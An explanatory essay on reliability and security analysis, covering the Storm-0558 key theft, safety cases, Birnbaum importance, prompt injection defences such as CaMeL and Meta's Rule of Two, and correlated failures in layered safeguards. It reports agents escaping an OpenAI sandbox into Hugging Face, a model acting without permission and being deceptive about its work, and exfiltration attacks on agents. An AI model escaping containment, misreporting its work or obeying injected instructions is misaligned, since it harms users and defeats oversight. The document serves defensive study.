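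When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, which is data that identifies the user to the mail service. Microsoft signs the token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and get in without a password. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Three conditions should have kept the State Department's mail safe, but none of them was met.

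The first was that the key was secret. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group might have obtained it, but still didn't know when the board finished its review nine months later.

The second condition was that a key that old should no longer work. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed doing so. At the time, the company replaced signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage that involved the manual process. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams that an old key was still active.

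The third was that a key for consumer accounts couldn't open an organisation's accounts. Microsoft kept separate keys for the two, but it had begun listing both kinds in one place at customers' request. It hadn't adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell the keys apart, so the mail service for organisations accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft learned of this flaw only during the intrusion.

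Whether one failure alone causes harm depends on whose mail is at stake. A working stolen key was enough to get into a consumer's mailbox, but the group needed both the key and the flaw to get into the State Department's. An assessor who considered each condition separately would have concluded that neither failure alone could expose the State Department's mail, since a stolen consumer key should not have worked there and the flaw was useless without a key.

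Step 2 therefore has to cover combinations as well. Engineers use the term "minimal cut set" for a set of failures that together cause the harm, where every failure in the set is needed. The set here had two members. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. It takes less work to assume that every untested condition has already failed and then check the others one at a time. This would have shown that the safety of almost every mailbox Microsoft hosted depended on keeping one consumer key secret.

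The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June. It had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its security team had written an alert rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", for that log. Few if any of the other victims had the log, and Microsoft hadn't detected the theft. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it was a victim too, and later records showed that the group had been reading the department's mail since at least 6 June.

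Microsoft invalidated the key in late June. The group almost immediately turned to phishing to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that this one change had cut off its access to all of them. Retiring the key on schedule in 2021 should have done the same, without anyone needing to know how the group got the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, partly because other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

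### False assumptions in OpenAI's tests

Storm-0558 was an outside group that attacked a finished product. In July 2026, OpenAI found that a safety condition in its own research systems was false. It had assumed that its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, would contain the agents it was testing, but the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the incident added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way of executing code and assessed individual jobs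 before letting them resume. In August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to better-secured environments. Because one condition did not hold, work stopped on many projects that were unrelated to the original test but depended on the same kind of containment.

By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It now also asks teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is the kind of direct test described in step 3, and OpenAI has to keep repeating it because a later model may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one.

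Another assumption concerned a model built to work on its own for long periods. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had taken unwanted actions without permission when employees used it. The company paused the internal deployment and built new tests from these failures. It argues that such tests should resemble real use, including in task length, and it found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely afterwards. That finding is valuable because a test is a good measure of a condition only if models that pass it fail less often in use. However, the evidence comes from one company's report on its own model, and tests built from past incidents, like a list of past attacks, can miss new kinds of failure.

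A new version of a model can behave worse than the old one. GPT-6.1 Astra was tested before its planned release, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with a task without asking for the user's permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI cancelled the release. When the email company's supplier introduces a new model, every condition about the assistant's behaviour therefore needs testing again, although the old results for passwords and mail servers still hold.

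### Where an improvement counts most

Once an assessor has rough reliabilities for the conditions, Birnbaum importance helps with step 4. It is named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum and measures the gain in the reliability of the whole system per unit gain in one part. If the parts fail independently, it also equals the difference between how reliable the system would be with that part certain to work and with it certain to fail:

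$$I_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial r_i} = R(r_i = 1) - R(r_i = 0).$$

When a system needs every part, the second term is zero, and by Lusser's law the importance of a part is the product of the reliabilities of the other parts.

If four conditions have reliabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90, the product is 0.873. The importance of the weak condition is $0.99^3 \approx 0.970$, and that of each strong one is $0.99^2 \times 0.90 \approx 0.882$.

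| Change | Importance | Improvement | Gain for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the weak condition from 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.970 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Make one strong condition perfect | 0.882 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Make all three strong conditions perfect | – | 0.01 each | 0.027 |

Halving the failure rate of the weak condition, which raises its reliability to 0.95, does more good than eliminating every failure in the other three. The conditions differ in importance by only a tenth, so the weak one is the better target mainly because it has more room to improve. The advice to work on the weakest part therefore assumes that the improvement is affordable. In this example, the company can justify paying up to about five and a half times as much for that improvement as for perfecting one of the strong conditions. If it costs more than that, the company should start with a strong one.

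Cost hardly matters once a condition's reliability is zero. While the email company's password is on a public page, every other condition in the list has zero importance. The password's secrecy is as important as before, because its importance depends only on the other conditions, so an assessor can calculate that importance before anyone has checked the password. Birnbaum importance shows where an unexpected failure would do the most damage, but a test is needed to find out whether one has happened.

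### How many people should work on it

The conditions that safety requires depend on how hard people choose to work at maintaining them. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian distinguishes three ways their efforts can combine. Reliability can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link), or the largest (best shot).

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* illustrates the difference with a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If two champions settle the dispute in single combat, only the best knight matters. In a war of attrition, the outcome depends on the sum of all the citizens' efforts.

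In Varian's model, each person $i$ gains $v_i$ if the system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort $x_i$, so they choose their effort to maximise

$$P(F(x_1, \dots, x_n))\,v_i - c_i x_i,$$

where $F$ is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts and $P$ is the chance that the system works. Suppose that $P = 1 - e^{-F}$ and that everyone values a working system at 1. Someone acting alone keeps going until another unit of effort adds less than it costs, which happens when $e^{-x} = c$. The system's reliability is then $1 - c$.

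Suppose three people have costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. (These numbers and the formula for $P$ are invented.) Under total effort, the person with the lowest cost does all the work, the other two do nothing, and reliability is 99%. Under weakest link, nobody gains by trying harder than the person with the highest cost, so reliability is at most 95%. It can be lower, because if one person does nothing, the others have no reason to do anything either. Adding a fourth person with a cost of 0.20 leaves total-effort reliability at 99% but lowers the weakest-link maximum to 80%. If the fourth person's cost were 0.005 instead, total-effort reliability would rise to 99.5% and the weakest-link maximum would stay at 95%.

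Varian showed that as a group grows, a system becomes more reliable if its reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort (total effort) and less reliable if it depends on the minimum (weakest link). Anderson and Moore applied this to software. One careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, so correct code depends on the minimum effort, while testing may depend on the sum. They concluded that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers.

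The advice to hire competent programmers is better supported than the advice to hire fewer. In the model, extra people do harm only because some of them find effort harder than anyone already there does. Varian also shows that the number of people makes no difference to a weakest-link system if they are all identical. Lusser's law gives a different argument for a small team. If each programmer has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw, ten of them produce a sound program 90% of the time and five do so 95% of the time. But this argument holds only if the five don't make more mistakes when they do the work of ten.

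At the email company, anyone who can edit the mail server's rules can undo the restriction on outgoing addresses with one careless change, so few people should have that power. When more people read random samples of the assistant's messages, their efforts add up, so the company can assign as many people to that work as it can spare. Varian draws a similar distinction for liability. Where efforts add up, it is efficient to charge the losses to whoever could have prevented them most cheaply. Where safety depends on the weakest link, that generally isn't enough, and he recommends a standard of care that everyone has to meet, with liability for those who fall short. A company could set such a standard for every team responsible for a necessary condition.

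### Safety cases and the sum of doubts

A safety case turns the list of conditions into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured and defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. If the argument depends on all of its claims, it is a conjunction, and its strength follows the categorical model.

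Suppose a safety case makes twenty claims and the assessor is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. Claims about one AI system are rarely independent, but a lower limit holds in any case. The chance that at least one claim is false can't be more than the sum of the separate chances. If $q_i$ is the doubt about claim $i$, then

$$\Pr[\text{all claims true}] \geq 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n).$$

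With twenty doubts of 1% each, the assessor can be at least 80% sure of the whole. The doubts are like damage in the gradual model because they add up and use up a margin.

| Confidence in each of 20 claims | Lowest possible for all 20 | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |

If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the twenty claims, the lower limit on confidence in the whole is zero, and the actual figure depends on how the claims are related. To be 99% sure of the whole without assuming independence, the assessor can allow an average doubt of only 0.05% per claim.

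The calculation also needs the easily overlooked claim that the other twenty are enough. If the assessor is 90% sure that the list is complete, the lower limit drops from 80% to 70%, the same reduction as from ten of the other claims combined.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such frontier training run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.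 In the terms used here, OpenAI is questioning whether the list of necessary conditions is complete.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the recommendations, and most of them translate easily into claims:

- Training does not reward the model for cheating on its tasks.
- Developers track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if it does so too often.
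- The automated graders that score the model don't see its step-by-step reasoning, so it has no incentive to disguise that reasoning.
- The sandbox has withstood attacks by versions of the model itself, and so has every service that the model could reach.
- Live monitoring detects misbehaviour and pauses the run before it leads to harm.
- Nobody, including the model, can alter the records of what it did.

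If only one of the claims is false, the consequences depend on which one it is. If the records can be altered, there is no immediate harm, but investigators can no longer rely on them. If the model recognises tests, the rest of the safety case is weaker, because the evidence for many other claims comes from tests.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the model doesn't recognise tests. If it doesn't, the test evidence is conclusive and all twenty claims are true. If it does, the evidence is worthless, and each claim has an independent 50% chance of being true. The assessor should then be 95% sure of each claim. Adding up the doubts gives a lower limit of 0% for the probability that all twenty are true, and multiplying gives 36%, but the correct answer is 90%, because all the doubts have the same source. The assessor can avoid the error by listing "the model doesn't recognise tests" as a separate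 claim, counting the doubt about it once, and judging the other claims on the assumption that it is true. The safety case also shows where more evidence would help most.

OpenAI's guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside the company or by the public, so following all of them during training wouldn't show that the model is safe to release. thezvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thinks developers who fully implemented them would be far ahead of present practice. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage.

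### When another safeguard catches the failure

People who build several layers of protection object that treating safety as a product of conditions overstates the risk. They reason, as OpenAI does about its own safeguards, that if one layer fails, the others can still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

The objection is correct about a carelessly written list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sandbox holds 90% of the time and monitoring catches 90% of escapes before they do harm. Harm requires both to fail, which happens 1% of the time if they fail independently, so the reliability is 0.99. Someone who lists them as two necessary conditions would multiply them and get a reliability of 0.81, which puts the risk at 19% instead of 1%.

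The mistaken product also overstated the value of a better sandbox. Because monitoring backs up the sandbox, its Birnbaum importance is only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Raising its reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore adds 0.005 to the system's reliability, whereas the mistaken product gave 0.045.

The assessor can fix this by listing the two safeguards as one condition, "either the sandbox holds or monitoring stops the model in time." Safety requires this condition, so the assessor can multiply its value by those of the other necessary conditions as before. The value of 0.99 depends on the two safeguards failing independently, which needs a separate check.

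The claim that a failure will be caught "in time" also needs evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its staff to pause a suspicious activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At that pace, the agents would have had about an hour instead of more than 30. But OpenAI built the system in response to this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence than a new failure would be. Business Today also reports a new failure, from September, in which the monitoring flagged a breach of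 containment within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Whether monitoring counts as a second safeguard depends on the harm at the top of the list. If the harm is that an agent breaks into another company after a day of trying, an alert within half an hour leaves plenty of time to stop it. If the harm is that the agent reaches the internet at all, the alert comes too late, and the sandbox is a necessary condition again. The sandbox is also necessary if the agent needs only ten minutes to do the damage.

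## Removing a condition that an attack needs

Monitoring and review can stop an attack only once it is under way, and some attacks finish too quickly to be stopped. A defender can avoid this problem by removing something the attack needs. In AI, this approach has been studied most for prompt injection, because nobody knows how to make a language model immune to it.

### How prompt injection works

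A language model receives all its text as one sequence, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and any email it has to summarise. It can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest, so it may follow an instruction in the email.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker may be a third party and the user may be the victim.

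Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, which means any text or image that an attacker can put in front of it.
- It has a way to send data out.

An agent that can't send email can still leak stolen data if it can load an image from a web address, because it can put the data in the address. Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated such thefts, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The makers promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the channel that carried the data out.

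Let $d$, $u$ and $s$ stand for the three conditions, each 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $q$ be the chance that the model obeys a hidden instruction. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

$$P = d \times u \times s \times q.$$

The email company's assistant starts with all three conditions present, so $P = q$, the invented 2% from earlier. Only a change in the design can set one of the first three factors to zero, and each such change costs the company something:

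| Condition removed | Change | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It can't open customer records | Answer questions about a particular order |
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from staff | Answer customers, which is its main job |
| Way out | It can write only to addresses on file | Reply to a new customer, or to an old one who writes from a new address |

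The last change has the smallest downside here. In June 2026 OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a similar option, Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode only for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because it appears to rely on fixed rules rather than another AI model's judgement.

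### The dispute over safety margins

In September 2025 Willison and The Economist disagreed about whether AI engineers should aim for zero risk. The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’* agrees that the three conditions together are dangerous, but it recommends the methods of Victorian bridge builders, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built more strongly than their calculations required. Programmers learn to treat a security hole as an error that disappears once they fix it. The Economist considers this attitude wrong for language models, because their output is partly random. It argues that more training and better prompts reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, so engineers should work with safety margins, error rates and an agreed tolerance for risk.

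The article suggests that a company could use a more powerful model than the task needs, because such models are harder to trick. The company could also limit how many outside queries a model accepts, depending on how much damage a malicious query could do. The article adds that systems should fail safely, and that a model that needs some secrets shouldn't have access to all of them.

In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison mostly accepted the approach for engineering but rejected it for security, where "99% is a failing grade". If 1% of attacks get through, an adversary will find one that does. In his view, the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three conditions.

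If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. With a filter ten times as good, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, and emails cost almost nothing to send. Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either side. If the attacker sends 300 copies of one message, they may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker can also learn from each failure and change the next message. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that a calculation that ignores such learning underestimates the risk of an eventual breach.

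Margins are still useful after an attack succeeds. Suppose the company has 80,000 customer records and its software lets the assistant open at most 1,500 a day. If someone notices the theft within a day, the thief gets less than 2% of the records. Margins also work well against accidents, because nobody is searching for gaps in the company's defences. Halving the rate at which the assistant confuses two customers halves the expected number of misdirected records. Even against an adversary, blocking 99% of attempts can be good enough when each success costs the company little. If a stranger could extract only a €5 voucher, 300 attempts would cost the company about €15.

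The best argument for margins is that they protect against dangers nobody has listed. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that anyone can list and quantify all the risks of a system built on a language model, especially when adversaries adapt. They recommend borrowing strategies that don't need such a list, including factors of safety and designs that hand control to a person when something unusual happens. Unlike a rule about addresses, which helps only against thefts by email, a daily limit on records helps against any misuse of the assistant's access.

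The Economist's point about randomness is weaker. A language model's output may be unpredictable, but the mail server is ordinary software and can apply the same rule to every message. The company can therefore set a fixed limit on what the model's output does, even if the model is unpredictable.

Recent models have resisted injection much better than the 2% in the invented example would suggest. Willison describes a public challenge in which some 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They made about 6,000 attempts, and all failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models in "auto mode", where a second model checks each action before it runs. But attacks with a 0.4% success rate could also fail 720 times in a row, and 300 attempts at that rate would have a 70%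 chance of succeeding at least once. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, and filters that pass a fixed set of tests often fail against people who study them and design new attacks. Willison accepts that the labs have made attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a rule for designers. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of these properties within one session:

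- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

The third property is broader than Willison's, because deleting a file counts even if no data leave the system. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision from a person or some other reliable check. An agent can also change which of the properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

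Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's inbox. It can keep its access to private mail and to messages from strangers if it sends new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has approved the draft. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking. In a study that Anthropic published in 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and were at one point asked to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative, which it says would have blocked 89% of the commands, and approving code isn't the same as reading emails. Still, if approval works this badly for email, it multiplies the risk by about 0.86, while a working restriction on recipients multiplies it by 0.

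The rule has another gap if the agent keeps a memory. An instruction that the assistant saves from a stranger's email on Monday could take effect on Tuesday, in a session with no mail from strangers. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by attaching labels to stored data, so that restrictions on its use carry over from one query to the next. The model that plans the agent's actions never sees the stored content.

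Meta doesn't claim that the rule makes an agent safe. The rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, spam or false statements in the agent's answers, and Meta recommends using it alongside other protections.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) adopt the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns limits what an agent can do.

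| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model decides on its actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that document wrongly classified |
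| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Distort what the second model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

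Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. An attacker who has hidden instructions in a calendar entry can change the text of the email but not its recipient. The boss might still receive a false schedule, or a request to approve a payment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the planning patterns to make a personal email assistant only slightly less useful, because its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. The invented company's assistant is harder to protect because its job is to do what customers ask, and a customer may be an attacker. No trusted person gives it a request that it could turn into a plan. The action selector suits it better, since the assistant could read each email and choose from a short list of actions, such as sending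 the order status to the address on file, sending a returns form or passing the message to staff. A hostile email could then cause a wrong choice but couldn't create a new action. The company would lose individually written replies, and staff would have to answer every unusual question.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines code then execute with a check on the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

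1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result with tags that limit its use.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies and blocks any call that breaks them.

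The first three steps guarantee that hidden instructions can't add an action to the program. The fourth protects the data used by the actions already in the program. For example, a policy can stop an email that contains private data from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that either allows email or doesn't. If the sandbox allows email, an attacker can still get data out in a plausible message.

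The guarantee makes agents less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so the researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's results.

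They also showed that the guarantee can fail when agents call one another, even if CaMeL protects each of them. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetches the data and the second summarises it, and neither agent's planner sees the planted text. But the second agent puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as trusted, so its planner adds a step that emails the attacker.

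In a larger test with 949 attacks on each model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. Every attack that still worked had crossed from one agent to another in this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and no attack succeeded. The change lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points.

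Attacks on GPT-5.5 also had a success rate of zero without CaMeL. This is weaker evidence of safety than the same result with separate channels, where the design explains why attacks of this kind fail. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks outside this benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that other tests have found successful attacks against every frontier model they covered.

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner can't see the screen and has to prepare for every window that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for simpler tasks. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of large models when counting the best of five attempts at each task, but only 28% with a single attempt.

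An attacker also keeps more influence here. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included dismissing cookie notices. CaMeL's guarantee still held because the attacker hadn't added an action to the plan, but the agent ended up on a website the attacker had chosen. Policies offer little help because "click at this point" could mean anything, whereas software can check an action like "send this email to this person".

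### When a zero is only a small number

The restriction on the email company's mail server has a similar weakness. It blocks mail to any address that isn't on file, but a thief can get an address on file by becoming a customer. The company needs a narrower rule, that a customer's record can go only to that customer. To apply it, the software has to track whose data a message contains, which is the purpose of CaMeL's tags.

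The narrower rule also fails if the assistant can change the address on file. In 2026 hackers asked Meta's support chatbot to link Instagram accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. The email company's assistant can't edit records, and this limit now has to be on the list of safety conditions.

Willison describes two more rules from 2026 that had gaps. The first, from Anthropic, let Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed or that had come from a search, so that an attacker couldn't make Claude put private data into an address. But Claude could also follow links on the pages it opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap. The second rule let Microsoft's Copilot Cowork send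 emails without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those emails could contain images from outside websites, and loading an image could send data to an attacker.

Against repeated attempts, a fixed rule that may contain a mistake is much better than a filter that stops 99% of them. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the rule works and assumes that it otherwise gives no protection. The chance of a theft is then at most 1%, whether a stranger tries once or 300 times. With the filter, the chance rises from 1% for one attempt to 95% for 300 independent attempts. Any change to the software makes it uncertain again whether the rule works, so the company should retest the rule after each change.

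### Multiplying steps and adding routes

An assessor can compare several ways a harm could happen by building a model of each. Touzet and colleagues divide this work into two parts. In the first, the assessor describes the chain of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm. An event tree works forwards from a first event and branches wherever a protection either holds or fails, while a fault tree works backwards from the harm to its possible causes. In the second part, the assessor estimates how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be.

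The probability of the whole chain is the product of the steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(E_1) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1) \times P(E_3 \mid E_1, E_2) \times \dots$$

Here is an invented chain for the email company over one year, before anyone has tested its mail server:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| A stranger tries to steal records by email | 0.5 |
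| At least one hostile message gets past the filter | 0.8 |
| The assistant obeys at least one of these messages | 0.25 |
| The mail server lets the records out | 0.1 |
| Whole chain | 0.01 |

The third figure must apply only to messages that have passed the filter. It may be much higher than the figure for hostile messages in general, because a message subtle enough to pass the filter may also fool the assistant. A benchmark score for resistance to injection can help estimate this step but not the other three. Touzet and colleagues make the same criticism of AI risk assessments that stop at measuring a model's capabilities. Where data are missing, they suggest structured interviews with experts and simulations that use a range of values for each step. The resulting estimate may still be rough, but other people can see which step they disagree with.

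If tests show that the mail server never lets records out, the probability of the last step becomes 0, and so does the probability of the whole chain. A stranger could still find the database password and copy everything. If the chance of that is 0.1% each year, closing the email route lowers the company's total risk from about 1.1% to 0.1%. Further work on hidden instructions would not reduce the remaining risk.

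The routes can also differ in how much harm they do. Gutfraind and Bier give the standard formula for total risk, in which $f_i$ is how often an event happens in a year and $c_i$ is the damage each time:

$$R = \sum_i f_i c_i.$$

If a theft by email exposes 1,500 records and a stolen password exposes all 80,000, the expected loss is 15 records a year through email and 80 through stolen passwords. Closing the email route prevents about nine in ten thefts but only 16% of the expected loss. The remaining risk may even grow, since a thief who fails by email has more reason to look for a password.

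The same applies to routes within the assistant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses "effective blast radius" for the harm still possible when all controls are working. In one example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person must approve each message. Approval limits what the agent can send, but doesn't remove its access to sensitive records or stop the data from leaving by another permitted path. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send. The email company could let the assistant open only the record of the customer whose email it is answering, so an unknown route out would expose one record at a time.

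Touzet and colleagues found that five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They want AI developers to do the same, but a developer can't derive a fixed guarantee from the inner workings of a model that nobody fully understands. For now, a company that needs one has to get it from the software around the model.

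## Checking whether layered safeguards fail together

Few AI safeguards are guaranteed to work, so developers combine several, each meant to stop the harm if the others fail. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that developers are adopting this strategy, known as defence in depth, across training, deployment and later monitoring. The strategy's value depends on how often the layers fail at the same time.

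### Why layers are attractive

If harm occurs only when every safeguard fails, and the safeguards fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together with probability

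$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or once in ten billion cases. Ten poor techniques would then be 100 million times safer than one good one, and nobody would need to build a perfect safeguard. But if the ten are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, they still fail 10% of the time. They are then ten times worse than the single good technique.

The usual picture of layered safeguards is James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. But holes can also line up for other reasons. Slices cut from the same block, for example, are likely to have holes in the same places.

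### Pricing in the shared failures

Real safeguards usually fall between full independence and perfect correlation. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, covers the cases in between with one extra number. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each layer's failures into those that happen separately and those with a shared cause that defeats every layer at once. The share of the second kind is $\beta$. If each of $n$ layers fails with probability $q$, then all of them fail together with a probability of about

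$$P \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^n.$$

Take two layers that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, both fail in 1 case out of 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, the probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.001081,$$

or about 1 in 900. Shared failures account for more than nine tenths of that risk, although they are only a tenth of what goes wrong with either layer.

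| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | No failures shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

More layers can't bring the risk below $\beta q$. With a tenth of the failures shared, the third layer lowers the risk slightly and the next seven do almost nothing. Halving the shared part to 5% would give two layers a risk of about 1 in 1,700, which is lower than ten layers achieve at 10%. Shared failures also mean that Dung and Mai's ten techniques offer much less protection. If a tenth of their failures are shared, all ten fail together 1% of the time, as often as the one good technique.

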